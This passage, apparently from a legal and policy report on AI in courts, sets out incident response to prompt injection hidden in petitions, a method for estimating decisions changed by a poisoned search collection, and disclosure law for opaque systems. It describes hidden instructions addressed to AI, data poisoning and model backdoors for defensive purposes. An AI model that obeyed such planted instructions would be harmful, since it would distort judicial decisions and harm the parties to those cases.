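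These records would address the main criticism of Draft One, but they cover less than CNJ's list. The law's minimum audit trail does not include the model version, its instructions or its settings, so an expert might know what the tool produced without being able to reproduce it. That could matter in an attack, because a person being filmed controls what they say near the camera, which makes the recording untrusted content, like a petition.

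### Responding in order

Suppose a clerk finds a sentence in white text, addressed to AI, in a petition that the court's AI assistant summarised last week. The court should respond in seven steps.

1. **Preserve the evidence.** Staff copy the original file without converting it, save the log entries and freeze the versions of the model, its instructions and its search collection. A supplier's routine update could otherwise destroy the only system on which anyone can repeat the test.
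2. **Contain the attack.** Staff isolate the passage and stop using the assistant on similar documents, which clerks read themselves for the time being.
3. **Note the detection in the case record.** Once a person has confirmed the finding, the court adds the certificate that CNJ recommends. It should also state whether anyone had already used a summary of the contaminated file.
4. **Tell the parties.** Each side receives the passage, the affected summary and a chance to comment. The filer may have an innocent explanation, and the opponent is the person most likely to notice a missing argument.
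5. **Find other affected decisions.** Investigators search for the same text, the same filer and other cases that used the same contaminated source.
6. **Correct the decisions.** A judge reconsiders each affected case from the original documents.
7. **Report to the security authority.** The full report gives the method, the versions involved and the number of affected cases, so that other courts can check their own systems.

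Two of these steps may need to happen earlier. If the assistant is sending confidential files to an outsider, staff should disconnect it at once, even if they lose some evidence. They should also send the security authority a short initial warning on the first day, because another court may be using the same tool.

In Brazil, court teams known as ETIR handle cyber incidents under CNJ Resolution 396/2021 and, where appropriate, report them to CPTRIC-PJ, a national centre for the judiciary. CNJ extends this process to manipulation of AI systems, including suspected contaminated filings, poisoned search collections and failures to separate suspicious text.

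CNJ gives good advice on preserving evidence, containing the attack, recording its detection and reporting it. It also mentions controlled reprocessing (running a request again under known conditions), but it has no step for finding or correcting other affected decisions. An authority that stops after the report will therefore fix its software without remedying the harm to the people affected. CONPEDI criticises Brazilian law for lacking rules on preserving digital evidence, freezing versions and rerunning systems, which leaves each judge to improvise.

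### Finding the affected decisions among 5,000

If the hostile text was in a few petitions, a search may find all of them. Identifying the affected cases is harder if the text was in a source that the system used for every case. In an invented example, a court's AI tool uses a shared collection of past judgments to sort petitions into "urgent" and "ordinary". Staff discover that one document in the collection contains a hostile passage, and the tool has sorted 5,000 petitions since someone added that document.

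Investigators first rerun all 5,000 petitions with nothing changed. Language models often generate text partly at random, so some answers differ between runs. In this rerun, 150 petitions (3%) receive a different label.

The investigators then remove the hostile passage and run the petitions again with the same model version, instructions and settings. This time 200 of the 5,000 petitions, or 4%, receive a different label. That is 1 percentage point more than in the earlier run, so the passage probably changed about 50 labels.

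The number 50 is an estimate. If the two reruns are independent, random variation alone would make any value from about 14 to 86 plausible. More ordinary reruns would measure the normal level of change more precisely.

The count also does not show which 50 petitions the passage affected. About 150 of the 200 changed labels might have changed anyway, and a label alone does not show whether the passage changed it, so a person has to review all 200. At half an hour each, this takes 100 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 5,000.

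Repeated runs can help staff decide where to start. If the tool labels a petition "ordinary" in all ten runs with the passage and "urgent" in all ten without it, the passage almost certainly made the difference. If the label varies both with and without the passage, the tool is simply inconsistent on that petition. A person still needs to read the petition, because an unreliable label can harm someone even if no attacker caused it.

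The attack may also have affected some of the 4,800 petitions whose labels stayed the same, since a random change could have hidden its effect. The court's staff could check a random sample of 300 of them. If they found no affected petitions, the court could be 95% confident that the attack had affected no more than about 1% of the group, or 48 petitions.

This method is much harder to apply to summaries, because nearly every rerun will change some of the wording. Investigators would have to compare something more stable, such as which of the parties' arguments each summary includes. The method also fails if the supplier has deleted the old model, because a rerun on the new version would mix the effect of the hostile passage with that of the update.

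### Reopening a decision

A changed label does not always lead to a wrong decision. A judge may have noticed that a petition was urgent despite its label and dealt with it the same day. Reviewers therefore have to check how the person was affected as well as how the output changed. They should start with people who may have lost their liberty, home or income.

A different judge or clerk should review each case without seeing the manipulated summary, because someone who has already formed a view from the summary may read the file to fit that view. The affected person should not have to prove that the attack changed the result, because the authority has the logs and the model and is far better placed to investigate.

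Correction is fairly simple while a case is open, but once it closes, time limits may matter more than the evidence. Brazil's Code of Civil Procedure generally allows two years after the final decision in a case to bring an action to overturn it. In US federal courts, a party who relies on an opponent's misconduct normally has one year from the judgment. A claim of fraud on the court itself has no fixed time limit but is harder to prove. If a court spends 14 months on a technical investigation before telling anyone, a US litigant could miss the one-year deadline for the easier claim.

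The legal ground for reopening a case may also be uncertain. If the winning party hid an instruction in its own petition, the loser can point to that misconduct. But if an unknown person contaminated the court's search collection, the winner did nothing wrong, and the loser needs another legal basis. Courts could reduce this uncertainty by deciding in advance how they will treat manipulation of their own systems.

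Benefits agencies can often reconsider their own decisions without waiting for an appeal. If an attack may have caused an agency to stop someone's payments, the agency should restore them while it reviews the case, because a claimant who is evicted during the review may not get their home back. If the review confirms the original decision, the agency can try to recover the money.

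## Challenging an AI system's output in court

If an authority won't correct an AI system's mistake, the person affected may have to go to court. She could argue that the system is unreliable in general, that someone used it badly in her case, or that an attacker tampered with it. The authority or its supplier usually holds the evidence for all three arguments.

### What the challenger has to show

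A challenge normally has four stages.

1. The person finds out that an AI system played a part in her case.
2. She persuades the court that information about the system is relevant to something in dispute.
3. If the supplier claims trade secrets, she explains why she needs each secret item.
4. She uses the material, usually with an expert's help, to show that the output is wrong or that the other side has not proved it reliable.

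The third stage can be circular, because a person may need to see the secret material to explain why she needs it. In *State v. Tybear Miles* (2026), a murder case that reached the New Jersey Supreme Court, police had run a man's Instagram photograph through face recognition software. Prosecutors gave the defence four pages of results from what appeared to be two searches. Miles was eighth of ten candidates in one list, while pictures of him filled the first five places in the other. The state police had no record of any search. Miles's lawyer told the judges he did not know whether the software's source code, the instructions its programmers wrote, would help his client.

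A person who suspects tampering is in an even weaker position, because the proof may be in logs that someone has deleted. The New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Francisco Arteaga* (2023) describes an earlier case, *Robertson*, in which a driver wanted the data and repair records of the device that had tested his breath. Each recalibration had erased the data, and a private company held the repair records. The court upheld his conviction and said he was responsible for demanding the repair records from the company.

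The party that presents evidence must usually show that it is reliable. This rule gives little protection when AI influences a case without appearing as evidence. Police can use a face match to choose a suspect, show his photograph to a witness and rely only on the witness at trial. The defendant then has to raise the match himself.

### Six rulings on secret systems

The table compares five US rulings with one from the EU's highest court.

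| Case | What one side withheld | Main reason | What the court decided |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Loomis*, Wisconsin, 2016 | How a risk score weighed the facts about him | Supplier's trade secret | No disclosure, but judges must receive written warnings about the score |
| Houston teachers, federal court in Texas, 2017 | Formulas and code behind performance scores | Supplier's trade secret | No disclosure, but the teachers could take their claim to trial |
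| *Pickett*, New Jersey, 2021 | Source code and development records of DNA software | Supplier's trade secret | Disclosure to the defence under a protective order |
| *Arteaga*, New Jersey, 2023 | Eleven of 13 items about a face recognition search | The police in New York held them | Disclosure of all 13 |
| *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, EU, 2025 | How a company assessed a customer's credit | Trade secret | An explanation she could understand, with a court or regulator to weigh any secrets |
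| *Miles*, New Jersey, 2026 | Most information about the searches | Police had used them only to investigate | Disclosure of the tools and how police used them, but not yet of source code |

Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two lesser charges after a drive-by shooting in which he denied taking part. The judge mentioned his high COMPAS risk scores when sentencing him. The Wisconsin Supreme Court found it sufficient that Loomis could check the answers and public records behind the scores, and that the scores did not determine the sentence. It required that judges be warned, among other things, that the weights are secret and that some studies have questioned how COMPAS classifies minority offenders. These warnings give judges reason to be cautious, but they cannot help a defendant find a mistake in his own score.

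The Houston school district used scores from the software company SAS when deciding which teachers to dismiss. The teachers' expert could not reproduce the scores. The district would not promptly correct an error in one teacher's score, because the correction could change everyone else's. The judge reasoned that if trade secrets made the scores impossible to verify, the district should stop using the scores for dismissals, which would leave the trade secrets intact. In a later settlement, the district agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they could not verify. An agency that cannot get access from its supplier could likewise stop using unverifiable output for such decisions.

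In the New Jersey Appellate Division's *State of New Jersey v. Corey Pickett* (2021), prosecutors relied on TrueAllele, a program that analyses DNA mixtures too small or complex for traditional methods. It calculates a likelihood ratio. A ratio of 1,000 means that the DNA data would be 1,000 times as probable if the suspect had contributed to the sample as if an unrelated person had. A programming error could change the ratio without leaving any sign in the laboratory's report.

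The judges noted that no independent reviewer had checked whether TrueAllele correctly implemented its mathematical method. They also pointed to errors that code reviews had found in a breath-testing device and other DNA programs. STRmix (2021), the developer of one of those programs, objected that some briefs in the case contained incorrect statements about its software.

In *Arteaga*, the New Jersey Appellate Division extended disclosure to technology that prosecutors did not plan to use at trial. A face recognition search by the New York police had suggested Arteaga, and two witnesses then picked his photograph. The court considered the search relevant because, if the software had suggested the wrong man, the witnesses would have been choosing from photographs that did not include the robber. It allowed the identifications as evidence but gave the defence information it could use to question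 them. It also held that prosecutors had to obtain this information, because the New York police had searched on their behalf.

Arteaga's success came too late to help him much. Route Fifty's *A hollow victory in fight to bring transparency* (2024) reports that police charged him with little other evidence, although he said he had never been to New Jersey. He later pleaded guilty, so no jury considered whether the search was reliable.

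The trial judge in *Miles* ordered disclosure of the same 13 items, and the New Jersey Appellate Division (2025) left the order in place. In June 2026, the New Jersey Supreme Court rejected this automatic use of the list. Justice Fasciale, who also wrote the *Pickett* opinion, required prosecutors first to identify the software, its maker and version, its performance figures, the database and the operator. They also had to disclose the photograph that police submitted, any edited copies and the matches. Miles can still ask for the source code if he shows a particular need.

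This order of disclosure partly solves the circular problem, because an expert who knows the version can look up its test results and known flaws, then explain what else the defence needs. The court did not name access logs or security records, but it said that its examples were not a complete list. A defendant who suspects tampering should therefore ask for those records specifically.

The ruling also protects only defendants in New Jersey. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that misidentifications had led to at least eight wrongful arrests across the United States. The court relied on a criminal defendant's right to a fair trial, so Lesley (2026) asked what protects everyone else (*In New Jersey, Fair Trials Demand Facial Recognition Disclosure*). People stopped by police because of a false match but never charged get no pretrial disclosure.

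### How a protective order works

A protective order lets a party's expert examine confidential material without making it public. The judge decides who may see it and what they may do with it. The arrangements for a program like TrueAllele might be as follows.

1. The judge names the experts and lawyers who may have access. They agree to use the material only in this case.
2. The supplier provides the source code, the outside software it depends on, the test records and the list of known bugs, on a computer with no internet connection.
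3. The expert reads the code, runs the program on samples with known answers and then runs it on the evidence in the case.
4. The expert writes a full report for the court and the parties, and a public version that does not reveal the code.
5. When the case ends, everyone returns or destroys their copies.

The terms of access determine whether an inspection is useful. According to the Harvard Cyberlaw Clinic (2020), TrueAllele's developer, Cybergenetics, had offered access that limited the expert to handwritten notes and did not allow running the code. An expert who cannot run a program may spot a suspicious calculation but cannot test whether it changes the result. Forensic Magazine's *Corey Pickett Case Puts New Jersey Courts and TrueAllele Head-to-Head* reports that Cybergenetics had claimed trade secrets in more than ten earlier cases and that courts had always sided with it.

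The order also needs penalties that a supplier can trust to prevent violations. The Associated Press (2021) listed contempt charges and suspension of a professional licence among the possible sanctions in *Pickett*. These should deter most experts, whose careers depend on courts accepting them as witnesses.

If the expert finds a flaw, secrecy could prevent the expert from telling other defendants who may face evidence from the same program. The order should therefore let the expert ask the judge for permission to warn them. In one New York case, a federal judge made public the code of a DNA program that the city had used in thousands of prosecutions. The New Jersey Appellate Division reported that a review of the code showed the program to be unreliable.

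### What the code of a trained model cannot show

Reviewing source code works best for a program whose developers wrote its rules, as with TrueAllele's mathematical model. A face recognition model learns most of what it does from examples and stores the result in its parameters. Two such models can have identical code but different parameters, so one could contain a backdoor that the other lacks.

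The defence expert in *Arteaga* therefore asked about the training data and how well the model performed on images like those in the case. An expert needs different material for each kind of error.

| What the expert wants to know | What the expert needs |
|---|---|
| Did the programmers implement the method correctly? | Source code and test records |
| What did the model learn, and from whom? | Parameters, training data and their origin |
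| How well does it handle images like this one? | The same version, and permission to run new tests |
| Did the operator influence the result? | The original image, every edited copy and the full list of candidates |
| Did someone tamper with the input or the model? | The original file, access logs and a trusted copy of the model for comparison |

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain models, even access to all the parameters would not reveal every backdoor. The operator's choices may also matter more than the model. The biometrics expert Michael King told the New Jersey Supreme Court that police may set a very low similarity threshold so that a search always returns a full list. If the man in the Instagram photograph was not in the database, such a search could still have returned ten other people.

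### Proposed Rule 707

In US federal courts, Federal Rule of Evidence 702 requires expert witnesses to have enough facts, use reliable methods and apply them reliably to the case. An expert who relies on AI has to meet this test. But Furman (2026), in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules*, explains that the rule does not clearly apply if a party presents AI output without an expert. The witness might be someone who ran the system without knowing how it works. Proposed Rule 707 would apply the same test to such output.

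Proposed Federal Rule of Evidence 707 is not in force and may never be. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules held two hearings on it and received more than 70 written comments, according to the committee's *Agenda Book* (2026). In May 2026 the committee revised the text but did not send it out for further comment. Proskauer's *Machine Generated Evidence Challenges the Federal Rules* reports that the committee that oversees it took no action in June. The drafters scheduled a discussion with technical experts for 15 October. Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimated that any version was more than three years from taking effect.

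Many critics thought the original term "machine-generated evidence" was too broad. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) pointed out that the term, taken literally, covers a computer printout. The revised draft refers to artificial intelligence instead, but defines it to include any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by people. Courts could still disagree about whether this definition covers simple scoring software.

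The Washington Legal Foundation also argued that the rule would encourage unreliable evidence. Other critics feared the rule would make it easier to present AI output without an expert. According to Law360's *Key Details To Know As Judiciary Rules Face Decisive Votes*, the law professor Andrea Roth replied that courts already allow this. The revised draft strengthens her case because it normally requires an expert to explain how the system produced the evidence, and accepts other proof only in exceptional circumstances. The party presenting the evidence would also have to give the other side reasonable notice.

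Commenters disagreed about whether there is a problem to solve. Some wanted to wait and see how AI develops, while the American Civil Liberties Union and the New York City Bar Association said parties were already presenting such evidence without experts, especially in criminal cases. LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026) adds the objection that the rule would cause lengthy side disputes. It probably would, but a dispute before trial is less of a burden than an appeal after a wrongful conviction.

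Under the explanatory note to the draft, judges would consider the training data, independent testing, what the system records and deletes, and whether anyone can reproduce the output. If nobody can explain how a system reached its result, the judge should usually exclude the result, though the party presenting it could overcome this by proving a low error rate. That exception is reasonable for ordinary mistakes but not for deliberate attacks, so judges should also ask for adversarial test results where tampering is a real possibility.

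Rule 707 would not have helped Arteaga or Miles, because it covers only output that a party presents at trial. Defendants in their position will still depend on disclosure rules.

The committee has a separate draft, Rule 901(c), for recordings and other items that someone may have fabricated with generative AI. A person who calls a video a deepfake would first have to present enough evidence for a reasonable person to find that it is one. The other side would then have to prove that the video is more likely genuine than not. The committee is holding the draft back for now, partly because only 15 judges in a survey said they had dealt with deepfake issues. The first requirement would stop parties from challenging recordings without a reason, but it could be hard to meet if the other side has the only original file.

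### England's presumption about computers

Criminal courts in England and Wales presume that a computer was working properly unless there is evidence to the contrary. Section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984 had required the party using computer evidence to show that the computer worked. Parliament repealed that section in 1999, and the presumption replaced it, according to Mayer Brown (2025).

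From 1999, the Post Office prosecuted branch managers for theft and fraud because its accounting system, Horizon, showed money missing. *The legal rule that computers are presumed to be operating correctly*, published by Bentham's Gaze, describes how the Post Office relied on that rule. By 2015, courts had reportedly convicted more than 900 people on the basis of Horizon data. In December 2019, a judge in a civil case that branch managers brought against the Post Office found that errors in Horizon could have caused the apparent losses.

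Counsel's *The presumption that computers are reliable* says the threshold for overcoming the presumption is low, and once a defendant meets it, prosecutors must prove beyond reasonable doubt that the evidence is reliable. In practice, a branch manager who knew only that her accounts did not add up could not point to a particular fault. Fujitsu, which supplied Horizon, kept a log of known errors, but the Post Office at first resisted disclosing it in the civil case.

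The presumption saves time, and few people would want a prosecutor to call a software engineer whenever a text message's timestamp is used as evidence. Thimbleby, in *Law reform driven by understanding computers*, acknowledges that it speeds up cases and avoids technical inquiries, but calls it naive. PROBabLE Futures (2025), a research project on AI in criminal justice, argues that the burden of proof should move to the party that relies on software. It considers the present burden unmanageable for defendants because even experts may struggle to explain an algorithm.

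The argument is stronger for AI than it was for Horizon, which did not use trained models. Accounting software that shows a false loss is malfunctioning, but a face recognition model can misidentify someone while working as designed. Evidence that the computer worked properly therefore does not show that the match was right. A court could keep the presumption for routine records such as timestamps, and require disclosure of error rates and known faults before anyone relies on a model's output.

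The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) invited views on reform in January 2025. In September 2026 its web page still listed it as a closed call for evidence, which suggests that the government had not published a response. Until the law changes, a defendant should ask early for error logs, records of software changes and details of who could alter the data remotely.

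### The right to an explanation in Article 86

Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person require an organisation that used an AI system to give "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right applies if the organisation based the decision on a high-risk system listed in Annex III, other than one for critical infrastructure. The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

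A claimant who lost her benefit after a high risk score could therefore learn that the score led to an investigation and which facts mattered most. The article does not mention source code, training data, test results or logs, so she would need another legal route to get them.

The right under Article 86 also does not cover systems that are not classified as high-risk, which may include some tools that only summarise files. EU or national law can restrict the right, for example to protect a criminal investigation, and it applies only where EU law does not already provide the same right. The Digital Omnibus postponed the rules that classify systems as high-risk, though not Article 86 itself, so most people will probably be unable to use the right before December 2027.

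EU data protection law already offers something similar for fully automated decisions. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a mobile phone company refused a woman a contract costing about €10 a month after an automated credit check. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in February 2025 that she was entitled to know how the company had used her data. A complex formula would not be enough, but the company could explain how different data would have changed the result. If it claimed trade secrets, it had to show them to a court or regulator, which would decide how much she could see.

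Neither right is designed to uncover an attack. Suppose someone has poisoned the data behind a benefits score without the agency's knowledge. The agency could honestly tell a claimant that her rent payments raised her score, and this explanation would meet the legal requirement. She might notice that the reason makes no sense, but she would need someone with access to the model to find the cause.

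### When the court used the AI

Parties usually know less about a judge's software than about the other side's. A litigant can influence a judge's AI summary of a file by hiding an instruction in a filing, and the opponent has no chance to respond. This is a good reason to tell the parties more about the summary than they would learn about a clerk's memo. Clerks' memos and judges' notes are normally confidential, and an AI summary can seem like the same kind of internal document.

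Some judges voluntarily disclose that they used AI. In *VP Evans v HMRC* (2025), a British tax judge wrote that he had used Microsoft's Copilot Chat to summarise documents and had checked the summaries himself. In the Connecticut hidden-text case, the judge acknowledged using AI-assisted tools while preparing his decision, according to the National Law Review. In the two US federal cases with invented quotations, the judges confirmed the use of AI only after they had withdrawn their rulings, in letters to a senator.

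Judges' formal duties to disclose their use of AI are weak. The guidance for judges in England and Wales says they do not generally have to describe their preparatory work. Under CNJ Resolution 615/2025 in Brazil, a judge who uses generative AI to help write a decision may choose whether to mention it, but the court's system must record the use automatically. A Brazilian litigant who suspects that an AI summary was manipulated can therefore ask for that record, although the resolution does not guarantee access to it.

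A party who wants to know whether a court uses AI should ask openly in writing rather than plant a hidden instruction, as the Connecticut litigant did. The request could ask whether anyone used AI to summarise, sort or draft, which product they used, what documents it received and who checked the result. If an AI summary affected the decision, the party could also ask to see it. A judge may refuse because deliberations are confidential, but could still say whether the tool processed the whole file.

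Disclosing that a court uses AI gives an attacker very little help, though courts might worry that disclosure invites manipulation. The Connecticut litigant hid instructions without knowing whether the court used AI to review filings, which it did not. Disclosing the product's name and version helps an attacker more, because the attacker can practise on the same assistant.

The summaries could reveal the most about the model. A law firm with 300 cases before one court could compare 300 summaries and learn which wording the model tends to repeat. A person with one case would learn much less about the model from one summary, but might notice that it left out her best argument. A court could give both sides the summary only on request and after a ruling, and look for repeated wording in filings from firms that make many requests. It could keep its detection thresholds and current instructions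 confidential but let an independent expert examine them.

Disclosing an AI system's summary after the ruling would give parties a fair chance to discover manipulation in time to appeal. But they could not correct the summary before it did harm, so a court should disclose it earlier if someone presents a specific reason to suspect tampering.

### Questions for a judge or lawyer

The answer to each of these questions depends partly on the answers before it. A poor answer shows what the other side still has to prove, though it does not prove that the output is wrong.

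1. **Which version of the model, its instructions and its settings produced this output?** An answer that gives only a product name suggests that nobody can repeat the result.
2. **What exactly did the system receive, and where is the original file?** If the other side has only a converted or edited copy, hidden text or changes to an image may have disappeared.
3. **Who could alter the input, the search collection or the model?** "Only authorised staff" suggests that nobody has considered litigants, contractors or the supplier.
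4. **Can an independent expert run the same version on the same input?** A supplier that cites trade secrets but refuses any protective order may be trying to avoid a test, and not just a leak.
5. **Who tested the system, and did the tests include cases like this one?** A single accuracy figure from the supplier may conceal poor results on blurred photographs, unusual claims or particular groups of people.
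6. **Has anyone tried to make the system fail on purpose?** "We have had no incidents" suggests that nobody has looked.
7. **What do the logs show about changes, warnings and the person who checked the output?** Missing logs mean that the other side cannot rule out tampering, and the court should be slower to rely on the output.
8. **Which flaws and attacks did the supplier know about on the day of the output, and had it fixed them?** "Everything is fixed now" leaves open whether the flaw existed on that day. A promise of complete protection is also a warning sign, since the suppliers who spoke to Smith admitted that no system can certify a document as free of prompt injection.
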